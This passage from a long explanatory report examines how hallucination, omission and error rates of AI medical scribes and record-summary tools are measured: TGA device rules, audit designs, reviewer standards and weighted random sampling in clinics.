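The question also has legal consequences in Australia, where the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical devices. The TGA does not treat a scribe as a device if it only turns conversations into written records and adds no clinical content beyond what the health professional explicitly stated. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or generates clinical conclusions is likely to be a device. If it is, the vendor must register it or meet the conditions of an exemption for decision-support software, one of which is that the product shows how it arrived at a recommendation. A "not for diagnosis" disclaimer does not change a product's status if its features suggest otherwise.

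In one of the TGA's examples, a tool that suggests billing or diagnostic codes falls outside the device rules because it matches codes only to terms spoken during the consultation and does not deduce diagnoses from implicit information. A scribe designed to infer "peptic ulcer" from symptoms and prescriptions would be making that kind of deduction.

Users told Australia's regulator, the TGA, that AI scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician did not state, according to *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, an article from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP). Developers replied that their products only summarise. In August 2026 the TGA moved to compliance action against suppliers whose scribes work as medical devices without approval, according to *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (The Medical Republic,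 2026).

The TGA is classifying products, and a scribe can be a medical device even when the diagnosis it adds is correct. But the rule makes it hard for vendors to tell a regulator that a scribe adds nothing to what the clinician stated, and then tell customers that diagnoses the clinician never stated should count as supported.

### Separate scales for support and severity

A reviewer can classify inferences using more categories than "supported" and "hallucinated". Abridge, a US company that sells an AI scribe, explains in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* that its internal guidelines use five categories of support.

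| Category | Test |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | The transcript fully and explicitly backs the claim |
| Reasonable inference | Other readings are highly unlikely, and most clinicians would confidently infer the same |
| Questionable inference | The claim is plausible, but so are other readings, and most clinicians would not be confident |
| Unmentioned | The transcript neither states the claim nor gives grounds to infer it |
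| Contradiction | The claim conflicts with the transcript |

Abridge's example of an inference is a note that mentions diabetes when nobody said the word, but the conversation covered continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c. Even this inference is not certain, because doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes. "Peptic ulcer disease" fits the category of questionable inference better, since reflux, which the sample note lists as a second diagnosis, could explain many of the same symptoms.

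A separate severity scale applies only to unsupported claims. A claim is "major" if most clinicians would expect it to harm care unless someone corrected it, or would see a non-trivial chance of substantial harm. It is "moderate" if some effect on care is plausible but substantial harm is unlikely, and "minimal" if it would have little or no effect. A single hallucination rate doesn't distinguish an invented detail about the patient's job, which could be "unmentioned" but "minimal", from a questionable inference about a drug allergy, which could be "major".

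If a study published the count for each category, readers could decide for themselves whether to count inferred claims as unsupported. Abridge does not publish such counts for its notes. It reports that its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims in an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. The benchmark included claims altered to be unsupported "to varying degrees", and the result does not measure how many unsupported claims are in the notes that doctors receive.

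### When the source is incomplete

Abridge also points out that a correct note may depend on judgements the clinician never said aloud. A reviewer who has only the transcript will count these as unsupported, even if the clinician would confirm them.

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two medical students in their final years of training mark every unsupported or contradicted passage in 100 summaries that doctors in Boston had written for patients going home. The students then did the same for 100 generated summaries, one from each of five model set-ups for each of 20 other hospital stays. They found 286 such passages in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the generated ones.

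| Writer | Summaries | Spans per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100 | 2.86 |
| Llama 2, trained on 100 doctors' summaries | 20 | 2.60 |
| Llama 2, trained on the same summaries with unsupported content removed | 20 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4, shown five doctors' summaries | 20 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, shown five summaries with unsupported content removed | 20 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, shown no examples | 20 | 0.45 |
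| All generated summaries | 100 | 1.14 |

The students' count does not show that the doctors made two and a half times as many errors, because the students checked statements against only one section of the hospital record, the Brief Hospital Course. The models wrote from that same section and had no other information about the patient, whereas the doctors had met the patient and could read the whole chart. Hegselmann and colleagues say that the doctors may have used information from elsewhere in the record, information nobody had written down, or plans that changed just before discharge. They warn that the restriction probably inflated the doctors' count, and that such statements should usually not count as errors.

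The types of unsupported content fit this explanation. Only 15 of the 286 spans in the doctors' summaries contradicted the source, and nearly all the rest added something to it. The students marked 35 unsupported statements about time in the doctors' summaries but only two in the generated ones, as expected if the doctors knew dates and schedules that the section left out. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) reprints one of the doctors' summaries, in which the doctor tells the patient to continue the usual doses of metoprolol and simvastatin. Neither drug appears in the hospital course excerpt printed with it, but the doctor could have found both in the patient's medication list.

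None of this proves that the doctors were right, because the students did not check the spans against the rest of the chart. Hegselmann and colleagues released a version of the data with all the earlier sections of each note, so other researchers could run part of that check. Those sections would not include anything the doctors knew but never wrote down.

A doctor who writes a new metformin dose in a summary may have just prescribed it, but a model that does so without support in its source is fabricating. The version of Llama 2 trained on the doctors' original summaries generated an instruction for one patient to increase metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose with no basis in its source. When Hegselmann and colleagues removed unsupported content from the training summaries, Llama 2's unsupported spans fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary.

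For a consultation, the most direct remedy is to ask the doctor. In the ulcer case, the doctor could say whether "likely peptic ulcer" was the working diagnosis, which no reviewer can tell from the transcript. It would be safer to ask before showing the doctor the draft, because a doctor who reads a plausible diagnosis may come to believe it was the original one.

### Whether clinicians can settle the matter

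Vachhani and colleagues treat the human rate as the benchmark. Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work for another scribe vendor, found a similar gap between machine and human reviewers but published both figures as a range instead of choosing one. Fox and colleagues report that Bergman's team compared AI notes with clinician-written notes for 385 simulated consultations across five countries. A calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

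In each pair, the higher rate is almost four times the lower, but the similarity means little because the pairs were measured differently. The 35.2% and 9.1% are shares of claims, as judged by two machine checkers. The 24.4% and 6.2% are shares of notes, the first judged by a machine and the second by people.

The clinicians' lower figure could mean that the automated reviewer flagged things that do not matter, or that the clinicians missed real errors. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in notes. The error rate clinicians report can therefore be too low, and a checker tuned to match it may miss the same errors.

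In a second study, Bergman and colleagues asked ten outside clinicians whether errors flagged by an automated checker were genuine. The clinicians' agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was only 0.24, and the checker's own agreement with them fell within the same range. AC1 has the same form as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no answers, its chance agreement P_e can never exceed 0.5, so the observed agreement is at most

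$$P_o = P_e + 0.24\,(1 - P_e) \le 0.5 + 0.24 \times 0.5 = 0.62$$

If the clinicians answered yes or no, pairs of them agreed on at most 62% of the flags on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses. A machine had already flagged all these passages, so agreement across whole notes was probably higher. But disputed inferences are likely to be among such passages, and the 10.4% in the Augnito test might have been quite different with other annotators.

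## One set of notes under four review standards: a 2026 audit of three AI scribes

Vachhani and colleagues changed more than the review standard between their two checkers, so their result can't show how much the standard alone matters. Fox and colleagues tested that directly in their August 2026 audit of three commercial AI scribes. They had one model judge the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. The model upheld 9.3% of them when told to reject any it could reasonably dispute, and 79.0% when told to judge as an informal reviewer would before signing the note. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

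### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

The audit used 142 consultations: all 57 in PriMock57, 45 simulated US consultations from ACI-Bench, and 40 that the team wrote. In 30 of those 40, the team planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, in different templates, while Scribes B and C wrote one each. Only Scribe C produced a note for one consultation, so there were 565 notes in total.

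AI models did nearly all the searching and reviewing.

| Step | Method | Suspected errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Claude Opus 5 went through each note and transcript twelve times, eleven times for one known kind of failure and once for anything else | 13,678 |
| Importance filter | The same model dropped the errors it rated as low importance | 5,898 |
| Review | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining error, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed | 618 |

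In the review step, the models were instructed to reject a suspected error if they could defend the note at all or if they were unsure. Acceptable defences included paraphrase, standard abbreviations, normal documentation habits, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance.

The two reviewing models agreed on 86.2% of the suspected errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Both rejected 4,663 and both upheld 423. They split on the other 812, of which GPT-5.4 upheld 195. Claude Opus 5 rejected 90.6% and GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3%, even though Claude Opus 5 was reviewing errors it had proposed itself, which could have made it too likely to uphold them.

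The 618 upheld errors fell in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0–35.6%). This may be an undercount even under the audit's own standard, because nobody checked the 7,780 suspected errors that the importance filter removed, and the reviewers could not uphold errors that the search had missed.

### The main kinds of error

Fox and colleagues used software to group the upheld errors by their descriptions. The five largest groups contain more than half of the errors. Because of the double counting, the table also gives the team's estimate of the number of distinct errors in each group.

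| Kind of error | Upheld | Distinct (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | The doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | The patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
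| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice but no diagnosis |
| Vague timing turned into a date | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | The doctor said on the telephone that an examination was impossible, and the note described a rash under physical examination |

All the missing diagnoses in this group came from Scribe A, in both of its templates, so they probably reflect how that product lays out its notes. Other kinds of error appeared across products. In two smaller groups, with 46 upheld errors between them, the notes recorded plans or options as done. One note said the patient had already had an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) when the doctor still had to arrange it.

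The test conditions probably inflated the error counts in two of the five groups. The scribes had no patient record, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex. They also calculated the date of "yesterday" from the day of the test, a method that would often give the right date in a real consultation. Without these two groups, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8% (20.8–29.0%). The two groups made up 22% of the upheld errors, and 37 of the 177 notes with an error had no other kind of error.

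Fox and colleagues warn against reading 24.8% as the rate for a scribe connected to patient records. Access to a record might not prevent some of the excluded errors, and it might prevent others that the calculation still counts. The exclusion also changes which product has the highest rate. Scribe C falls from 42.3% of notes to 30.3%, below Scribe B, which falls from 40.4% to 31.9%.

Claude Opus 5 graded 617 of the upheld errors for severity and rated 476 (77%) as critical. The filter and the reviewers had already removed much of the minor material, so this percentage doesn't mean that most scribe errors are critical.

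### The experiment on the review standard

For the experiment, Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the 565 notes and all 1,295 suspected errors in them that had passed the importance filter. They already had each model's separate judgements under the strict instruction. They then ran Claude Opus 5 again with the same evidence and settings but a lenient instruction, which was to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor, arguable or only a matter of documentation practice.

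| Reviewer and instruction | Upheld | Share of 1,295 (95% interval) | Notes with an upheld error | Omissions, as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% (6.0–12.9%) | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% (13.1–22.5%) | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both models, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits, strict | 134 | 10.3% (6.4–14.6%) | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% (75.8–82.0%) | 96.5% | 28.2% |

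The lenient review upheld all 134 errors that the full panel of three models had upheld, and added 889. The telephone call about ramipril shows how the two instructions could lead to different verdicts. "Continue ramipril" contradicts the doctor, so it should count as an error under both. "Known high blood pressure" is a fair guess from the drugs, and the strict instruction lists justified inference as grounds for rejecting a suspected error. A lenient reviewer could still mark the line for correction because nobody said it.

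The choice of review standard made the most difference for text under the wrong heading. The panel upheld 4.3% of these suspected errors in the sample, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. Most people checking a note would move a misplaced fact, even though it is easy to argue that it does no harm.

Adding a second model and a tie-breaker to Claude Opus 5 changed the share upheld by only one percentage point, which could be chance. But under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The headline rate of 31.3% therefore depends on the model as well as the instruction, so a study that reports only "strict AI review" doesn't give readers enough information to interpret its rate.

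Neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true share of notes with an error. The strict review rejects doubtful cases, so it can miss real errors. The lenient review includes trivial and debatable cases, and no clinician checked a random sample of the 889 cases it added, so some may not be errors. The instructions differ both in what counts as an error and in how to handle doubt, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Both reviews also covered only possible errors that the search had found and the importance filter had kept.

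A clinic could reasonably want either figure. The strict figure is closer to how often a note contains an error that is hard to defend, while the lenient figure is closer to how often a careful reader would change something.

### What the clinicians' blind checks show

Two clinicians judged samples of the suspected errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. The physician who co-wrote the study reviewed the 21 errors the panel had upheld, mixed with nine it had rated highly important but rejected. The physician judged 20 of the 21 upheld errors and all nine rejected ones genuine. A clinician with no other role in the study then reviewed 12 upheld and four rejected errors, and judged all 16 genuine.

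The checks suggest that most of the 618 upheld errors are real, but the samples are small. The 95% interval for the independent clinician's 12 out of 12 is 75.8% to 100%.

The clinicians' judgements of the 13 rejected errors also suggest that the panel dismissed many real ones. One rejection is hard to justify. A doctor explained that a rash that does not fade under pressure can be a sign of meningitis, and the note recorded that the patient had such a rash, when the patient's rash did fade.

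The panel rejected 1,697 suspected errors that it had rated highly important. Thirteen cases are too few to estimate with any confidence how many of these were genuine, and two of the independent clinician's four cases concerned the same exchange about medicines, written up by two products. If the physician's nine cases were a representative sample of independent cases, the Wilson interval for the genuine share would start at 70%. At that lower bound, there would be about 1,200 more genuine errors, almost twice the published count.

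The design is also a problem because Fox and colleagues included no deliberately false items. The two clinicians answered "genuine" for 45 of 46 items, and the results would look much the same if they had tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

In a separate blind check of ten omissions that the panel had rejected, the physician judged eight to be fair rejections and could not decide on two. The same physician disagreed with the panel on all nine rejections in the other check, but the two checks differed in selection, material and question. These ten omissions were chosen with no requirement that the panel had rated them important, and most came with only part of the note. The physician was also asked whether each was a real omission that the study should have counted.

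### Why so few omissions survived

The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions (78 of 1,284). If it had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, it would have confirmed about 315. It upheld suspected errors in doses and measurements most often, at 32.2%.

A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers, but to uphold an omission, the reviewer must also decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, which is much easier to dispute. Fox and colleagues point out that among suspected errors rated highly important, the panel upheld omissions about as often as errors overall (15.3% against 15.7%). The gap comes from the less important suspected errors, where, by subtraction, the panel upheld 2.8% of omissions compared with 7.7% overall. This makes some sense, because leaving out a minor matter may just be good summarising, whereas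 a false statement is an error even when the matter is minor.

To find out why the panel rejected omissions, Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort a sample of 40 rejections.

| Reason for rejecting the omission | Number of 40 |
|---|---|
| The fact was not important enough | 17 |
| The fact appeared elsewhere in the note | 10 |
| A note of this kind did not need the fact | 9 |
| The panel was wrong to reject it | 3 |
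| The fact was not in the transcript | 1 |

The physician disagreed with GPT-5.5 about the three supposedly wrong rejections and sided with the panel on all of them.

### Facts stated elsewhere in the note

The panel rejected ten reported omissions because the facts appeared elsewhere in the note, but most studies never mention whether they apply this rule. Suppose the note for the woman with the cough has an empty allergy section, but the plan says "avoid penicillin, previous rash". The panel would not count an omission. Some other annotation schemes would, because they require each fact to be in a particular section. The stricter rule makes practical sense because a doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic may read only the allergy section.

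The choice matters because clinical notes repeat facts. Fox and colleagues built a set of corrected notes for their companion paper and found that 32% of facts appeared in more than one place. The share was 51.6% among critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong.

The panel rejected 1,206 omissions from the dedicated search. If a quarter of them were facts stated elsewhere, as in the sample of 40, counting them despite the rule would add roughly 300 errors and raise omissions from 23.1% of all upheld errors to about 48%. Because the sample is small, that share could be anywhere from about 40% to 57%.

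These figures are probably too high, because some of the restated facts would also have been too minor to count. The share of restated facts is also uncertain. A pilot with 15 rejections found no restated facts, and the physician could judge only one of the three examples in the blind check.

### Omission shares in three earlier audits

Omissions made up 23.1% of errors in the 2026 audit, compared with between 54% and 86% in three earlier audits. The audits looked for errors in different ways, so the lower share is not evidence that the scribes in the 2026 audit left out less.

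*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial products on 11 scripts adapted from real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud and then looked for errors in the draft notes, so they already knew what the notes should contain. They found 127 errors in 44 notes, and 31 of the notes (70%) had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

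The other two audits used checklists. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 simulated consultations and a one-sentence prompt asking for a SOAP note. They ran each transcript three times and compared the notes with a list of facts that clinical experts expected to see. Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors. The study tested a general chatbot with a minimal prompt, so it is weak evidence about products built to write clinical notes.

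In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five scribe products on recordings from the earlier study's set of simulated consultations. Using checklists from that study, they found that 26.3% of the expected facts were missing or wrong. Omissions made up 76.3% of errors. The two studies share cases, checklists and two authors, so their similar results confirm each other less strongly than results from unrelated teams would.

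A checklist of expected facts makes missing facts easy to see but doesn't help reviewers notice additions. It also counts omissions that the strict panel might have dismissed as unimportant. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, notes had an average of 16.4 errors, but only 3.0 of them could have caused moderate or severe harm.

Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone could produce a spread as large as the one between the published audits. Their experiment only partly supports this. The omission share ranged from 22.3% to 33.9% depending on the reviewer and the instruction, a spread of about 12 percentage points, while the published figures differ by 32 points. Omissions made up 31.1% of suspected errors in the experiment, so even a reviewer who upheld every suspected error would have reported an omission share well below 54%.

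Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than reviewer leniency. The search is one possible cause, since only one of its eleven targeted passes looked for omissions. The companion paper also found that machine checkers detect omissions little better than chance, so the search may have missed some. The products could differ too. Biro used the same reviewers and scripts for both products, and their omission shares were still 29 points apart.

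The share of errors that are omissions is also a poor guide to how much a scribe leaves out, because it falls if the scribe makes more errors of other kinds. Counts per note are more informative, and they differ even more.

| Audit | Omissions per note |
|---|---|
| Three scribes, 2026 audit | 0.25 |
| Biro's two products | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| Anderson's five products | about 12.5 |

Differences between the products can't plausibly explain a fiftyfold range. A checklist counts each missing fact, while the strict panel counts only omissions it can't excuse.

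The 2026 audit compares most directly with a pilot in which physicians rated their own drafts, because both report the share of notes with an omission. That share was 15.4% in the audit and 18% in the pilot. The similarity is reassuring but could be a coincidence, because the reviewers were so different. CREOLA's 1.47% is a share of sentences, so the audit has no directly comparable figure.

### Limits of the test and the authors' interests

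The consultations were all in English, involved no real patients, and covered only UK primary care and US outpatient visits. The audit measures only the draft error rate.

The audit also had no doctors' notes for comparison. A high error rate for AI scribes would mean less if doctors' notes did as badly under the same rules. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, made such a comparison for Suki, a company that sells a scribe. According to Fox and colleagues, they reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits. The 31% happens to match the audit's headline figure, but it came from a single yes-or-no question about each note and covers only hallucinations.

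Scribes B and C processed replayed audio, while Scribe A received a finished transcript and so could not make speech recognition errors. This may partly explain why only 21.3% of its notes had an upheld error, about half the rate of the others. In tests by Anderson and colleagues, transcripts from four products contained an average of 13.9 substantive errors per consultation, and about a fifth of these reached the note. Scribe A also supplied half the notes in the audit, which lowered the overall rate. Under the lenient instruction, the differences between the three products nearly disappeared.

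The panel reviewed the full set of suspected errors only once, with settings that let its answers vary. The published intervals don't include that variation, so a repeat run on the same notes could give a somewhat different rate.

Fox and colleagues carried out the study at Composo, a London start-up that sells tools for checking AI output. McKay, in *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*, names Sebastian Fox as its chief executive and healthcare as one of its target markets. ZenML's *Building Continuous Evaluation Systems for AI Medical Scribes* (2026) summarises a talk in which Composo presented its own system for finding errors in scribe notes. An audit that finds many errors, and shows that the result depends on the checking method, helps to sell such a system.

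However, the team used none of its commercial products in the measurements and took its headline rate from the strict end of the range. It also published its instructions, the models' judgements and the code, so others can run the same audit on their own notes. The model calls for all 565 notes cost only about $530. Outsiders can't check the figures for Scribes A, B and C, because the team withheld the products' names and the text of their notes.

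## Sampling notes from working clinics: doctors who rated their own drafts

Tests on simulated consultations can't show how often a scribe makes mistakes with a clinic's own patients. UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, therefore had 31 doctors try a scribe for two months in 2024 and rate some of its drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors rated 356 of 7,545 notes (4.7%) and that 94.7% of the rated notes had no significant error. But the doctors largely decided which notes to rate, so the figure may not hold for the rest.

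### What the survey asked

The doctors looked for four types of error in each draft.

| Type of error | What the doctor looked for | Notes with the error | Serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | Information the doctor would have put in the note without AI | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | Inaccurate information that nobody discussed and the AI made up | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | Information from the visit that the AI included by accident or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
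| Bias | Content or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable or protected groups | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

"Hallucination" is narrower here than in CREOLA. The information had to be inaccurate, so a correct inference would not count. If the AI recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, that would be an accidental inclusion, because someone did mention the drug. Hallucinations and accidental inclusions together affect at most 74 notes (20.8%). Doctors had no fixed list of facts to check for omissions, so a doctor who habitually writes short notes would probably report fewer of them.

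The doctors also rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk).

| Rating | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|
| 0 | Advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave |
| 1 | An irrelevant detail, such as the patient's ability to use a computer |
| 2 | Results of an electrocardiogram reported as those of an echocardiogram |
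| 3 | A false statement that the patient was on methadone |
| 4 | A false statement that the patient had diabetes |
| 5 | No mention of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed |

Only errors rated 4 or 5 count as significant, and 19 notes (5.3%) had at least one. The methadone error was rated below 4, although it could easily change what another doctor prescribes. If the threshold were 3, the share would be between 6.5% and 15.4%, depending on how often errors occurred in the same note. Nearly a third of the notes (114) had an error rated 1 or higher. Errors rated 0 seem to be missing from the counts, because the published results label that rating "no concerns".

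In the abstract they submitted in October 2025, Taylor and colleagues reported serious errors in 2.5% of the same 356 notes. That matches the figure for hallucinations alone (nine notes), while the published 5.3% covers all four types of error.

The pilot's overall quality score is less useful for finding dangerous notes. Each error type is worth one point, and a note loses 0.2 points for each step on the harm scale, so a note whose only error is a hallucination rated 5 still scores 3 out of 4. The 11 notes that scored below 3 must each have had at least two types of error.

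### Which notes the doctors rated

UC Davis asked each doctor to rate ten drafts on each of two days within three weeks. Full participation would have produced 620 ratings, but UC Davis got 356 despite regular reminders. The median doctor rated 11 drafts, and the only endocrinologist rated none. Taylor and colleagues don't say who picked the two days or why doctors skipped drafts.

The sample was selective even before anyone opened the survey, because the doctors had volunteered for the pilot and using the scribe was optional. If they left it off for visits they expected it to handle badly, even the full set of 7,545 notes would overstate how well the scribe performs in routine use.

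Each doctor produced between 10 and 809 notes with the scribe, but most rated a similar number. A doctor who barely used the scribe could therefore influence the results about as much as its heaviest user. Weighting each doctor's ratings by their total number of notes would correct this imbalance, but not any bias from doctors choosing which notes to rate.

That choice could push the error rate either way. A doctor annoyed by a bad mistake may be keener to report it, which would make the rate too high. A doctor who skips the survey on a busy day may leave out the longest and most complicated visits, which would make it too low. If r is the error rate in rated notes, f the share of notes rated, and k the error rate in unrated notes as a multiple of r, the overall rate is

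$$r\,[f + (1-f)\,k]$$

Here r is 5.3% and f is 4.7%.

| Error rate in unrated notes | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| Half that of rated notes | 2.8% |
| The same | 5.3% |
| Twice that of rated notes | 10.4% |

The doctors rated so few notes that the overall error rate depends almost entirely on the notes they did not rate. Moderate selection would be enough to produce the last row, with doctors rating 2.4% of the notes that had a serious error and 5.0% of the others.

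The 95% Wilson interval for 19 of 356 notes is 3.4% to 8.2%, which excludes both 2.8% and 10.4%. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for doctors choosing which notes to rate, so collecting more ratings the same way would narrow it without bringing it closer to the true rate.

### Rating one's own notes from memory

The doctors judged the drafts against what they remembered of the visit. Half the ratings came within 3.9 hours of the end of the recording, but a quarter came after more than 21 hours. A doctor who has forgotten a detail can't notice that the draft left it out, and may accept an invented detail that sounds plausible. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers check notes against transcripts.

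Memory does have one advantage over a transcript, because the treating doctor knows the working diagnosis and what the examination showed, even if nobody said either aloud.

Each note had only one rater, so differences between notes can't be separated from differences between doctors. All 26 rated notes from ear, nose and throat specialists got a perfect score. Yet in the 21 of their notes with editing data, the specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. They may have been rewriting for style, or fixing problems that other doctors would have reported as errors.

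Studies at the University of California, San Francisco, avoided some of these problems by drawing past cases at random. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 doctors reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them, and each summary got two reviews. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) covered 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and omissions in 47%. These rates are much higher than those at UC Davis, but the task, the software and the reviewers all differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of self-selection.

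### Two deployed tools that summarise patient records

Hospitals also use AI to summarise existing patient records. The software can store every summary, so researchers can sample them without waiting for doctors to volunteer ratings.

Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, evaluated Inpatient Insights, a summary tool built into the Epic record system. AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026) describes the tool as intended to speed up chart review and reduce clinicians' mental effort. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues examined 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an AI detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small factual units and flagged 11.79% of those units as hallucinated.

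The headline rate of about one in eight is the share of facts that were flagged, not the share of summaries. It works out at about 4,770 flagged facts, or an average of seven per summary. The share of summaries containing a flagged fact could be anywhere from about 12%, if the flagged facts were concentrated in as few summaries as possible, to 100%, if they were spread evenly.

The detector agreed with doctors on 286 of 295 facts (96.95%) in a validation set. The nine disagreements could matter, because a detector that flagged nothing would agree on about 88% if 12% of facts were hallucinated. At the same error rate in the other summaries, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, or nearer 15% if all nine were misses. The validation facts came from only five summaries, too few to show how the detector performs across seven hospitals. Yesil Science doesn't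 explain how the team chose the 445 encounters.

Stanford's hospitals use ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, sampled 10% of the conversations from the tool's first 12 weeks of general use. The 719 summaries in the sample averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. They define a hallucination as a statement with no support in the retrieved parts of the record, and an inaccuracy as one that contradicts those parts. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim of either kind, so summaries with many pull up the combined average of 2.33.

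In the July 2025 pilot, the average was 2.49. The small fall does not prove that the tool improved, because both the users and their questions had changed.

Again, a model did the checking. The software cut each summary into 500-character passages and found up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether the record supported every clinically relevant fact in the passage. It had to reject anything a reader could infer only with outside knowledge, a stricter rule than the one Vachhani and colleagues favour. A true statement could also look like a hallucination if the search missed the right part of the record. Shah and colleagues give no figure for how often clinicians agreed with Gemini.

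Stanford's 2.33 unsupported claims per summary can't be fairly compared with Mount Sinai's seven because the counting methods differed too much. Mount Sinai's detector assessed each fact separately. At Stanford, Gemini gave one verdict per passage with an explanation of one or two sentences, and a second step counted the errors named in those explanations. Several errors in one passage could easily be counted as one.

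The Stanford figures also show why user complaints are a poor substitute for sampling. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users left feedback, and about two-thirds of it was positive, but the machine check found two or more unsupported claims in half of the summaries. Users may not have noticed these claims or may not have minded them, and the lack of feedback from about 95% of them doesn't show which.

### An audit with a random draw

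A clinic can get a more reliable error rate if it chooses the sample of notes itself from a list of every draft the scribe produced. The list should include any drafts that doctors ignored. Doctors were free to ignore drafts in a trial of AI-written discharge summaries that Stanford University (2026) describes.

Suppose a scribe drafts 10,000 notes in a month and the clinic can review 400. The clinic divides the notes by specialty, language and visit length, then draws at random within each group. It samples extra notes from interpreted visits because it suspects that the scribe handles them badly.

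| Group | Notes | Reviewed | With a material error | Weight per reviewed note | Estimated notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care in English, under 20 minutes | 6,000 | 120 | 3 (2.5%) | 50 | 150 |
| Primary care in English, 20 minutes or more | 2,000 | 100 | 6 (6%) | 20 | 120 |
| Specialist visits in English | 1,600 | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 | 80 |
| Any visit with an interpreter | 400 | 100 | 15 (15%) | 4 | 60 |
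| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 28 (7%) | | 410 (4.1%) |

Each reviewed note's weight is the number of notes in its group divided by the number reviewed in that group, so each reviewed note from a short primary care visit stands for 50 notes. Without weights, the clinic would report 7% instead of 4.1%.

The extra notes from interpreted visits make the overall estimate slightly less precise. The 400 notes carry about as much information on the overall rate as 348 from a simple random sample, and the adjusted Wilson interval runs from 2.5% to 6.7%. But the extra notes make the estimate for interpreted visits much more precise, with an interval of 9.3% to 23.3%. A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 16 such visits. If two of those had errors, the interval would run from 3.5% to 36%.

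The reviewers have to check every sampled note. If they replace a long or messy consultation with an easier one, they bring back the selection problem of the UC Davis pilot. When a recording is missing, the clinic can report how much the error rate would change if that note had an error. Ideally, someone other than the treating doctor compares the draft with the recording and then asks the doctor about any inferences. A second reviewer should independently check at least some notes.

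The clinic also needs to save the exact text that the doctor saw, because the same software can write something different the next time. When the Mount Sinai team regenerated 385 summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

This audit measures only the draft error rate, and 400 notes are far too few to measure very rare errors.

### Repeating the draw after updates

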